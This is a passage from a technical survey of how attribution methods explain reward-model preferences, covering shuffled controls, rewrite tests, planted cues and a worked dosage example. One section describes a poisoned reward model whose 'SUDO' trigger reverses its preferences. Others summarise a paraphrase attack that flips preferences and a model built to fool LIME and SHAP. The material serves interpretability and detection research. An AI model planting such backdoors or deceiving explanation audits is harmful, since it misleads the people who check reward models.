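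In a separate experiment, they tested whether the credit pointed in the right direction. They estimated the gradient of expected accuracy from separate samples and compared it with the part of the update that only token-level credit can produce. The cosine between the two was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Training with this credit at a low weight was no better than training with uniform credit, to within 3 points. At a high weight, it was 12.4 points worse. During the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent while the cosine stayed at 0.97 or above. Credit can therefore point in the right direction and still train a worse policy, so a poor training result is weak evidence against an attribution.

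### What shuffling the weights can show

Token credit makes some updates larger than others, and this unevenness might help on its own. A control can test this by randomly shuffling the weights among a response's tokens. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, shuffling reduced DATC's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.57% to 32.62%, so the gain depends on which tokens get the large weights. P2T's experiments include no such control, although it would be especially informative there because P2T's token rewards differ so little within a step.

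Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, found the same pattern with a policy that writes database queries. Its rewards come from separate programs that check the format, whether the query runs and whether it returns the right result. To find the tokens relevant to one check, the researchers show the policy its own response again, with and without the information that the check uses, and measure how much its prediction of each token changes. A policy with seven billion parameters reached 71.55 per cent accuracy when each reward was spread evenly, 73.15 with weights based on these changes and 71.03 with those weights shuffled.

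In both experiments, shuffled weights did worse than uniform ones. Randomly placed weights with a mean of 1 give the same average update as uniform weights, but each update is noisier. A method can therefore beat its shuffled version partly because shuffling adds noise. On AlpacaEval, DATC beat its shuffled version by 17 points and uniform credit by 12. The reward score itself, from which DATC takes its gradients, was almost the same with shuffled weights (10.73) as with uniform weights (10.87).

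Beating the shuffled version shows that the positions of the weights carry some useful information, but not that it comes from the reward model. Shuffling also breaks the link between a token's weight and how certain the policy was, and between its weight and what kind of word it is. A rule that gave small weights to predictable tokens and large weights to the rest might also beat its shuffled version without using a reward model. To test whether the reward model contributes, one could keep DATC's formula and the policy's probabilities but replace the reward gradients with random vectors of the same length. One could also shuffle weights only among tokens of the same kind and similar probability.

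A method can also pass the shuffling test while putting much of its credit in the wrong place. Zhai and colleagues could check this on instruction-following tasks, because each checking program reads a known part of the response. For example, if the instruction is to end with a certain phrase, the program reads only the end. When a response satisfied a constraint, the part the program reads made up about a tenth of the tokens and got about 30 per cent of the relevance. This is nearly three times its share under uniform credit, but the other 70 per cent went to text the program never reads. Some of that text may have helped the policy to satisfy the constraint, so crediting it can make sense for training, but the attribution is mostly wrong as an explanation of the check's result.

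Singh and colleagues used a shuffled control without a training run. Shuffling their segment credit within each response lowered its cosine with the gradient of expected accuracy from 0.84 to −0.01. This shows that credit could not pass their test just by being uneven. Training with the unshuffled credit brought no improvement, so credit can clearly beat a shuffled control in a test of direction and still not produce a better policy.

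## Whether there is a correct ranking to check against

The views described so far differ on whether any test can show which of two rankings is right. Those who rely on intervention would test a ranking by editing the text. But removing a token also changes other things about the text, and the score may change because of those instead.

### What removal does to a response

Take the sentence "The tablets are very safe". Suppose that removing "are" lowers the reward score by 1 point because the sentence is no longer grammatical, and removing "very" lowers it by 0.6 because the reward model gives points for emphasis. Leave-one-out then ranks "are" above "very". Its value for token $i$ is the sum of two effects,

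$$R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) = c_i + d_i$$

where $c_i$ is the effect of losing the token's content and $d_i$ is the effect of damaging the text. If $d_i$ were the same for every token, it would not affect the ranking. It varies, because a sentence survives the loss of an adverb better than the loss of its verb. The fall in score is a single number and can't separate the two terms.

A reward model that lowers the score for bad grammar does depend on "are", as a defender of removal can point out. But most words in a sentence are needed for its grammar, so a ranking dominated by $d_i$ mainly shows which words the grammar requires, and it would look much the same for a good response and a bad one.

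Training also does little to determine how a reward model scores damaged text. Two reward models could give the same score to every well-formed response but different scores to text with padding in the middle of a sentence. They would rank responses the same way in every real comparison, yet leave-one-out could rank the tokens of a single response differently for the two models.

Reward scores can vary widely on text that nobody would write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for extreme responses to the prompt "What is the best thing ever?" by using gradients to propose token swaps. The highest-scoring string they report, at 9.68, is an ungrammatical jumble of praise and formatting marks ending in "Cheers friend!". The lowest, at −16.97, consists of fragments of code. Broken text can therefore score very high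 or very low, so $d_i$ may have either sign. Because these strings come from a deliberate search for extremes, they don't show how much an ordinary deletion changes the score.

The common ways of removing a token cause different kinds of damage:

| Way of removing a token | Length and position | Grammar | Familiarity to the reward model | Other reasons the score may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
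| Deletion | Text is shorter; later tokens move forward | Often breaks | Partial, since people do leave out words | Later tokens have new positions |
| Attention mask | Unchanged if the software keeps the original positions | Leaves a gap | Low | Code may read the score at the wrong position |
| Null token | Unchanged | Usually breaks | Low for padding in mid-sentence | The null token may have a meaning of its own |
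| Fluent rewrite | Usually changes | Intact | High | The rewriter may alter tone, style or other words |

Tests that keep only the top-ranked tokens alter a response the most, because they reduce it to a few scattered words. Kamp and colleagues' 2025 study of classifiers trained on random labels recognises that test inputs can be unlike the training data, but argues that this isn't a problem there because the training and test texts come from the same distribution. That is true of the full texts, but the study's deletion tests use texts with one token missing or only one left, and every training text had exactly 20 tokens.

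Koenen and Wright mention another option, retraining the model without the feature. The altered texts then resemble the training data, but the new network may have learned to rely on something else. If "Certainly!" and "Of course!" always occur together, a reward model trained without "Certainly!" can predict preferences just as well from "Of course!", even if the original model used only "Certainly!". Retraining therefore shows whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, but it does not explain the original network's scores.

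### Rewriting the response instead

Fluent rewrites avoid the broken grammar. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, were the first, to their knowledge, to explain a reward model's comparisons this way. They required the altered responses to be well-formed, which rules out random replacement of tokens. Their method has three steps:

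1. A language model, GPT-4o, picks out the words in both responses that bear on one of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness or verbosity.
2. It rewrites the chosen response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be better, and keeps its changes close to those words.
3. The reward model scores the new text. If the preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual. If the preference stays the same, it is a semifactual.

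In one of their examples, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the chosen answer vague lowers its score but leaves it ahead of the rejected one, whereas changing the chosen answer to encourage cheating puts it behind.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two reward models of 0.4 billion parameters and one of 1.4 billion, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured how often it found rewrites of both kinds, how close these stayed to the original and how much they differed from one another. These criteria suit rewrites but don't test an attribution. GPT-4o picks the words in the first step, so the words show what GPT-4o associates with an attribute, not what moved the score. A flip also depends on the original margin. If vagueness lowers the winning response's score by 1 point, it flips a comparison won by 0.5 points but not one won by 3. The change in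 the margin is more useful, and researchers can use it to check a claim such as "the flattery helped" without ranking any tokens.

*RATE* (2024) describes how rewriting a response to change one attribute also changes its grammar, tone and other attributes, and how these off-target edits affect the reward. It corrects for them by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a flattering response scores 3.0, a rewrite without the flattery scores 3.4 and a second rewrite that restores it scores 3.9. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that flattery lowers the score by 0.4. Comparing the two rewrites, which have both been through the rewriter, suggests that it raises the score by 0.5. This works if both rewrites contain the same off-target changes. If the second one polishes the text further, the estimate for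 flattery includes the effect of the extra polish.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows the size of the problem by using paraphrases to make reward models fail. The method starts with response pairs that a reward model judged correctly and finds the five tokens in each response with the largest gradients. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those tokens while trying to keep the meaning, and the process repeats until the preference flips, up to 15 times. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent open reward model, it flipped 41 per cent of such pairs from HH-RLHF.

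Since the procedure searches for flips, an ordinary paraphrase will usually have a smaller effect. Some of GPT-4o's changes were also not neutral. In one pair, a gentle opening about stress and alcohol became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Still, wording changes meant to be harmless can outweigh the difference between a good response and a bad one, so a single fluent rewrite is weak evidence about the attribute it targets. The paper does not compare the positions with the longest gradients to randomly chosen ones, so the flips don't show that those tokens matter most.

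Later work uses rewrites to train reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model degrade one attribute of an answer while changing as little else as possible, and adds the results to the training data. It calls these rewrites imperfect approximations of an ideal counterfactual that nobody can generate. Training on them at least exposes the reward model to the kind of text used in a rewrite test.

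### Every possible one-token answer

For very short responses, the exact effect of swapping a token is available. Christian and colleagues asked ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They submitted every token in each model's vocabulary as the whole response, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The difference between two of these scores,

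$$r(x, b) - r(x, a)$$

is exactly what the reward model gives for answering $b$ instead of $a$. It involves no baseline, no approximation and no broken sentence, at least when both tokens are words.

Most attribution methods must give the same result for a one-token response. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all assign the only token the full difference between its score and the score of the same baseline. The list of scores is more useful for checking gradient estimates. If $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the embeddings of two tokens and $g_a$ is the gradient at $a$, the linear estimate of the change in score from replacing $a$ with $b$ is $(W_b - W_a)^\top g_a$. A single backward pass is therefore enough to estimate the scores of all the other tokens, and the list shows how accurate those estimates are. No published study appears to have made this comparison, although it would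 test the approximation behind two of the credit methods in the previous section.

The list could also show whether a null token is neutral, because the vocabulary includes control tokens. In a Llama-based model with three billion parameters, the average token scored −6.8, "freedom" scored 3.4, and many of the lowest-scoring tokens, at around −11, were fragments of code. If a padding token scored as low as the code, it would be a poor replacement for a missing token, at least in a one-word answer.

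The rankings differ between reward models. A Gemma-based model from the same developer gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "felicity", while the Llama-based one put "freedom" first. On a list of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, the average Kendall correlation between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. Their average correlation with a ranking from people's online votes was 0.29. Each reward model therefore has its own correct ranking of these answers, which does not carry over to other models, and human preferences predict it only weakly.

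A ranking of words by reward score on one prompt may not hold on another. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored words on 54 variants of a prompt. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did when the prompt asked for the best thing, and lower when it asked for the worst. In a response of several paragraphs, the surrounding text can change a word's effect too. Scoring every possible response is impossible even for short phrases, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token responses.

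### Finding a cue that someone planted

Another kind of test uses a longer text but plants the answer in advance. The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues contains a small example on a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to use ten words related to authority more often, and then compared several measures of the change by how well each recovered those words. The obvious measure is $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are a word's probabilities before and after. The measure that recovered the words best weights this difference by the average probability:

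$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

If a planted word's probability rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the plain measure gives it 1.6. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million gets 4.6 and ranks higher, though it will almost never appear in an answer. The weighted measure gives the planted word 0.097 and the junk token almost zero. Without the planted words, there would be no such evidence for preferring one measure over the other.

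*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, comes closest to providing a correct ranking for token attributions on a reward model. It uses a public seven-billion-parameter model whose makers had poisoned 10 per cent of its training examples. When the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt just before the response, the model tends to reverse its preferences. This trigger flipped 92.5 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs that the model had judged correctly without it. Both responses share the same prompt, so the trigger's effect shows in the margin between their scores. If the better response leads by 2 points without "SUDO" and trails by 2 with it, removing the word raises the margin by 4 points.

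The paper ranks tokens with two methods, and neither attributes the reward score itself. Both start from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. One method adds up a token's activations on the features that rise most when the input is tampered with. The other trains a linear correction to the reward score on all the features, then ranks tokens by the size of the product of their feature activations and the correction's weights.

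The paper highlights the top three tokens under each method for the trigger, and the top five for two other kinds of tampering, appended phrases (such as a warning that the response may be harmful) and the paraphrasing described above. Both methods picked out the trigger and the appended phrases. On paraphrases, the highlighted tokens were scattered, and none was dominant.

The paper shows these results as highlighted examples. It doesn't report how much the two methods agreed or how often they found the planted text, though both would have been easy to compute. In a conversation of 60 tokens, three random highlights include a given token 5 per cent of the time, so a few dozen examples would be enough to distinguish a good method from chance. Agreement between the methods would have been weak evidence anyway, because both use the same autoencoder.

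The first method's success in finding the appended phrases is partly circular. It selects features that become more active when those phrases are present, so the features are likely to be active on the phrases themselves. The result for the trigger is less circular, because the method selected features using only their activations on response tokens, and the trigger is in the prompt.

The paper's interventions help to interpret the highlights. Suppressing the 200 selected features restored the correct preference in 95 per cent of the pairs that the trigger had flipped, compared with 14 per cent for 200 random features. The selected features therefore carry the trigger's effect. For appended phrases, the figures were 50 and 27 per cent. For paraphrases, they were 35.4 and 34.8 per cent, so the selected features were no better than random ones. The paper attributes the scattered highlights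 to wording changes that are also spread out. The features may also have little to do with why the preference flipped, in which case their highlights would be uninformative whether or not the cause is spread out.

The second method also highlighted the trigger, but its correction restored only 21 per cent of the flipped HH-RLHF pairs, which shows that finding a cue is easier than accounting for its effect.

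### An experiment that would bear on the dispute

No published study appears to have planted a cue in a reward model and then compared the standard attribution methods on it. The cue should be something that can come and go without breaking the text, such as the sentence "Here is the answer." Deleting the whole cue then causes almost no damage, so the fall in score is a fair measure of its effect. The experiment could run as follows:

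1. Take pairs of responses and an existing reward model with scores $r_0$. Insert the cue into half of the responses at random, in varying positions, and let $z$ be 1 for a response with the cue and 0 for one without.
2. Draw new preference labels with probability $P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r_0(x,y_1) - r_0(x,y_2) + s(z_1 - z_2)\big)$, where $r_0$ scores the text without the cue.
3. Train a new reward model on these labels. The loss is lowest when its score is $r_0 + sz$ plus an offset that depends on the prompt, so an ideal model learns that the cue is worth $s$ points.
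4. Measure what the cue is actually worth to the trained model by adding and deleting it in new responses.
5. Run every attribution method on those responses.

If $s = 1$, a response with the cue beats an otherwise equal response without it 73 per cent of the time. The fourth step matters because a network may not learn every effect in its data, as Koenen and Wright expected for weak effects in their simulations. Missing a cue that the model never learned should not count as an error in the attribution. If a method still highlights the cue in a control model trained with $s = 0$, it is reacting to the cue's position or wording.

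Shapley values, prefix differences and leave-one-out applied to the whole cue should all give a single additive cue about $s$ points. Two interacting cues make a more informative test, because each method then has its own correct answer. The table shows the credit for the first and second cue when both are present and together earn $s$ points, with each cue treated as one unit.

| How the cues earn the points | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Prefix difference |
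|---|---|---|---|
| Each earns half | $s/2$, $s/2$ | $s/2$, $s/2$ | $s/2$, $s/2$ |
| Either one is enough | 0, 0 | $s/2$, $s/2$ | $s$, 0 |
| Both are needed | $s$, $s$ | $s/2$, $s/2$ | 0, $s$ |

The views predict different results. If the methods disagree because they answer different questions, they should agree on additive cues, and each should match its own column when the cues interact. If some methods are wrong, those methods should miss even a strong additive cue. If the disagreement comes from how people compare rankings, all the methods should rank the cue near the top, but their rankings of the whole response should correlate weakly.

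The same data would show whether agreement is a sign of quality. For each response and each pair of methods, one can record whether each found the cue and how well they agree on the remaining tokens. The cue's tokens must be excluded because two methods that both find the cue agree about it by definition. If methods agree no better on responses where both find the cue than on responses where both miss it, their agreement is little reason to trust them. A method can also find the cue by chance. In a response of 200 tokens, a random top ten contains at least one token of a three-token cue 14 per cent of the time.

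The strength of the cue needs to vary, because almost any method will find a cue that affects the score ten times as much as anything else in the response. The most informative cases are those where the cue affects the score about as much as an ordinary phrase does. Most of the computation goes to Shapley values. Sampling 100 orders for each of 200 responses, each 200 tokens long, takes about four million forward passes per trained model, which is a reason to start with reward models of a billion parameters or fewer.

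### What planted cues leave open

A method that misses a strong additive cue planted in a reward model gives a wrong account of that model, but finding the cue shows only that the method can find cues of that kind. Planted cues consist of a few fixed tokens, which the model learns from altered labels. Correctness, tone and relevance to the prompt depend on many words at once, and the network may compute them quite differently. The results for "SUDO" and for paraphrases suggest that success with planted cues does not carry over to these qualities.

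Researchers could also plant a distributed feature, for example by awarding points for the share of short words in a response. The function would be known, but it might not give a useful ranking of tokens. Suppose short words earn a 200-token response 2 points in total, and each token contributes equally. Replacing one token changes the score by 0.01 points, which can be smaller than the rounding step of a 16-bit score. In that case, leave-one-out would return mostly rounding error. Replacing half of the tokens at once would reveal an effect of 1 point, but it would not rank the tokens, because no token should rank above another.

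## What to conclude when explanations of a preference judgment conflict

A developer who has two conflicting attributions of one preference still has to decide what to change in the reward model or its training data. Studies suggest that most people have no systematic way of making such decisions, though the studies cover users of classifiers and other predictive models, not of reward models.

### How practitioners choose

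For their 2022 paper, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. They typically look at the top five to ten features. Twenty-four thought that the raw values from different methods can't be compared, but 19 counted a mismatch in sign among the top features as a disagreement.

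A separate online study had 25 participants, about half of them from universities. Each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data and, for any pair that seemed to disagree, chose which explanation to rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method itself, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The survey gave participants short descriptions of the features and methods, with links to the relevant papers, but did not ask them to test either explanation on the network.

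Krishna and colleagues also asked about disagreement between explanations in everyday work. Of the 19 people who answered, 14 had encountered it. Seven of those used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five described no way of resolving it, and two would use a measure of fidelity to the model. The paper's figure of 86 per cent for those who relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

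Later studies found similar problems but did not cover how people resolve disagreements. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven found their explanation methods insufficient, and some said they struggled to compare explanations from different methods because they had no benchmarks. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 users of explanation methods, mostly academics. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight did not know which method to choose. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 10 partly because it was backed by rigorous research.

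Choosing an explanation by preference also makes abuse possible. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a review of failures in explainable AI, warns that someone can justify an unfair decision by presenting whichever of the conflicting explanations suits them.

### Checks to make before editing the text

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol. Confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Only if all of this matches should one report that the methods substantively disagree. For a preference pair, the protocol can be adapted as follows, with two further checks at the end:

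1. **Explain the same margin.** Use the same prompt, formatting and set of tokens that can receive credit. Attention has no attribution of a margin, because its weights come from each response separately, so it can only rank tokens within one response.
2. **Use the same units.** Suppose a method gives each of the eight tokens in an opening phrase 0.15 points, and gives a number later in the response 0.9. The number ranks first among tokens, but the opening ranks first among phrases, with 1.2 points.
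3. **Use the same baseline** and the same way of removing tokens, wherever the methods allow it.
4. **Take enough samples or path steps.** Four times as many random orders halve the sampling error of a Shapley estimate. If the top tokens change, sampling error explains part of the earlier disagreement.
5. **Repeat the runs** with different random seeds. If two runs of LIME pick different top phrases, its disagreement with another method needs no further explanation.
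6. **Compare the agreement with chance**, for instance by shuffling each attribution within the response and measuring agreement again.

For integrated gradients, the fourth step includes checking that the attributions sum to the change in the margin. If they don't, they are not the values the method should produce, but their ranking may still be useful. On the mixture-of-experts language model where Nguyen found large gaps between the sum and the change, the rankings did better than random ones for 91 per cent of output tokens in a deletion test. The size of the gap correlated only weakly (−0.26) with performance on that test.

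If a disagreement disappears at one of these steps, the developer has found its cause. Changing one setting at a time makes the cause easier to identify. For example, if a Shapley estimate and integrated gradients agree once both use the padding token as the baseline, their different baselines caused the disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, argues for treating disagreement as a source of insight into the model. That is reasonable after these checks, but before them the disagreement may only reflect the software's default settings.

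The protocol has a practical weakness in that plain gradients and attention have no baseline to match. Under a strict reading, no one could ever say that either method substantively disagrees with a Shapley estimate. Even when everything matches, the protocol only determines whether to report a disagreement, not which attribution to act on. To choose between attributions, the developer has to change the text and score it again.

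### The praise, the dosage and the full stop

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. Response A opens with "What a sensible thing to check!" and gives the usual maximum of 4 grams. Response B gives 8 grams, which is dangerously wrong. The reward model scores A at 7.2 and B at 5.1, a margin of 2.1. Gradient times input ranks A's opening praise first, a Shapley estimate ranks the figure "4" first, and attention from the final position ranks a full stop first. The three methods still disagree after the checks above.

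The developer now has specific suspects, and each edit costs one forward pass, compared with tens of thousands for a Shapley estimate. The developer leaves B alone and makes two separate edits to A (all the numbers are invented):

| Version of A | Score of A | Margin over B | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2 | 2.1 | 89% |
| Praise deleted | 7.0 | 1.9 | 87% |
| "4" replaced with B's "8" | 5.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

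Deleting the praise lowers the score by 0.2 points, and giving A the wrong figure lowers it by 1.7. This suggests that the preference in this pair depended mainly on the figure. But A still leads by 0.4 points with the wrong dose, so the figure was not decisive. The developer should find out what else in A keeps a dangerous answer ahead.

Making both edits at once would show whether the praise contributes to this. If the effects add up, the margin will be 0.2. If it is −0.5 instead, the praise adds 0.9 points when the figure is wrong and keeps the wrong answer ahead. The first test would have missed this because the praise adds little when the figure is right.

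These edits do not prove that the Shapley estimate is accurate or that gradient times input is faulty. The Shapley estimate compared the figure with a null token, while the edit compared "4" with "8". Replacing the figure with a null token leaves a gap in the sentence, and the effect could be quite different from 1.7 points. If the developer uses the version of A with "8" as the baseline, only one token differs, so complete methods and leave-one-out must all assign the whole 1.7 points to that token.

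Deleting the full stop will probably change the score very little, which would show that it is not worth editing. But if it follows the sentence about the dose, its hidden state may carry information about the figure to the final position. Attention could then correctly show where the final position gets information from, yet be useless for deciding which words to change. The developer could test this with activation patching, by running the model on the version of A with "8", copying the hidden state at the full stop into the run on the original A, and checking whether the score falls.

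Someone who chose by intuition, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did, would have picked the dosage figure and been right. They would have made the same choice, wrongly, if the reward had depended only on the praise.

### What one pair leaves open

The reward model may still favor praise in general, even though deleting the praise had a small effect. Removing one compliment may make little difference because A contains another. Deletion also shortens the response. If the model rewards brevity, removing the praise could lower the score by 0.5 points while the shorter length raises it by 0.3. A reward model might also add little to the score for praise in an answer about medicine but a lot for praise in comments on a user's poem.

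The large effect of the figure also does not show that the model can identify the right dose. The model may give higher scores to medical answers with smaller numbers. If A also contains "that is eight 500-milligram tablets", changing "4" to "8" makes the response contradict itself, and the contradiction may be what changes the score.

Further pairs can separate these possibilities:

- Replace the praise with a neutral sentence of the same length instead of deleting it.
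- Add the same praise to B, and to plain responses to many other prompts, including requests for feedback on the user's own work.
- Compare a correct answer without praise to a wrong answer with praise, to see whether praise can outweigh an error.
- Change the figure in A to 2 grams and to 40 grams, adjusting the number of tablets to match. If 2 grams scores at least as well as 4, the model may be rewarding caution and not accuracy.
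- Put the correct figure into B. If the figure has the same value there, B should gain about 1.7 points.
- Repeat the swap with other medicines, including some where the correct figure is the larger one.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates descriptions of what separates higher-scoring from lower-scoring responses, such as correct facts or explicit structure, and similarly checks each one by adding the feature to one response and removing it from another. The score should rise when the feature is added and fall when it is removed. Testing both directions is useful because the effects can differ in size. If adding praise to B raises its score by 0.9 points but removing it from A lowers A's score by only 0.2, the model does reward praise, but A's score depended little on it.

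The number of prompts needed depends on how much the effect varies. If adding praise raises the score by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts, 50 prompts give a standard error of 0.11. The average is then less than two standard errors from zero, and the developer would need about 144 prompts to reach three standard errors. The developer should also look at the individual changes, because an average gain of 0.2 could come from a small gain on every prompt or from a gain of 2 points on one prompt in ten.

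A suspicion raised by one set of prompts should be tested on new prompts. A developer who tries 20 edits on one pair of responses and reports the largest effect will tend to overstate it, because the largest of 20 noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

A conclusion about one reward model also may not hold for another that makes the same choice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare attributions between simpler models, such as tree ensembles and logistic regression, that made the same predictions. In 77 per cent of the comparisons, the models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8 per cent they shared none. A difference of one feature in three is a small disagreement, and these are not reward models. Still, a second reward model could score A higher because of its praise, so a developer who replaces the model needs to repeat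 the edits.

### What a pattern of agreement supports

The developer often has too many pairs to edit by hand, and so has only the attributions to go on. How strong a conclusion the attributions support depends on which methods agree and what they agree on.

| Pattern | Warranted conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All methods agree, including ones with different assumptions | The phrase is a strong candidate for what moved the score | Edit the phrase to measure its effect |
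| Only related methods agree | Their shared assumptions favour this ranking; count them as about one method | Add a method that works differently, or edit the phrase |
| Top tokens agree but signs differ | The score probably depends on these tokens, but the direction is unknown or varies with the surrounding text | Edit the tokens with the other top tokens present, then with them absent |
| No agreement above chance | No token ranking is reliable enough to act on | Compare sentences, or edit the text to test a specific suspicion |

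The signs can differ even when neither attribution contains an error. In the three-token example, $b$ has a positive Shapley value and a negative leave-one-out value because it overlaps with $a$. Before looking for such an interaction, the developer should check that the signs mean the same thing, since an attribution of B's score and an attribution of the margin have opposite signs for every token in B.

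When the methods agree no more than expected by chance, the reward model is not necessarily behaving randomly. The score may depend on a quality spread over the whole response, such as its tone, or the methods may be noisy on a text of that length. A particular phrase may also still have a large effect. In the dosage case, each of the three methods ranked a different feature highest, yet one swap moved the margin by 1.7 points.

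A rough calculation shows why agreement between related methods counts for so little. Suppose one of 20 phrases decided a preference, and each of two methods ranks that phrase first 60 per cent of the time. When a method is wrong, it picks one of the other 19 at random. If the methods make their mistakes independently, both are right 36 per cent of the time, and they agree on a wrong phrase only

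$$\frac{0.4^2}{19} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the time. Their agreement is therefore correct in about 98 per cent of cases. If one method is effectively a copy of the other, they always agree, and their agreement is correct 60 per cent of the time, no better than one method alone.

Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared baseline makes both methods pick the same wrong phrase in a fifth of cases. In the rest they are independent and each is right 75 per cent of the time, so each is still right in 60 per cent of all cases. Both are then right in 45 per cent of cases and agree on a wrong phrase in about 20 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 69 per cent of the time. These accuracy figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for reward models, but the fall from 98 to 69 per cent shows how much less reliable a modest shared weakness can make agreement.

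Someone can also exploit a shared weakness on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which both query a model with altered inputs unlike real data. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the altered ones. Both methods then make the model look harmless, and their agreement makes this false result look better supported. A test that edits a text but keeps it natural would be harder to fool this way, because the model would have to treat the edited text as a real case.

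### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey also propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. For a preference pair, the most important information is:

- The exact reward model, the prompt format, both responses in full and both scores.
- The quantity explained, such as the margin or A's score alone, and which tokens could receive credit.
- The units, and any step that took absolute values, rescaled the numbers or added up tokens into phrases.
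- The baseline or null token, and how the method removed tokens.
- The number of samples or path steps, the random seeds, and how much the top phrases varied between runs.
- The edits, with the full altered texts and their scores, including edits that had no effect.
- The known weaknesses that apply, such as saturation or redundant phrases.

The checklist also includes a randomisation check, in which the developer replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution. If the ranking hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the model learned. In the dosage case, attention might still rank the full stop first in a randomised network, and the highlight would then not be evidence of the reward model's preferences. Sarpong and Commey note that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because an attribution can depend on the trained weights and still be uninformative.

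Their ten items do not include the methods that the analyst tried but did not report, which matter a lot when methods conflict. A developer who publishes only the Shapley estimate for the dosage pair makes the evidence look unanimous. A developer who wants to show that the reward model is vulnerable to flattery could publish only the gradient times input result. A list of every method run, with its top phrases, makes this kind of selection visible.

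The conclusion should be specific enough for someone else to refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues include this requirement in a checklist for research papers, and it also suits reports on a single model. Anyone with access to the reward model can check the claim "Replacing 4 grams with 8 grams in response A lowers the margin from 2.1 to 0.4." For a broader claim such as "The model values medical accuracy," the developer needs to list the medicines and wrong figures they tried and state what result would have counted against it.
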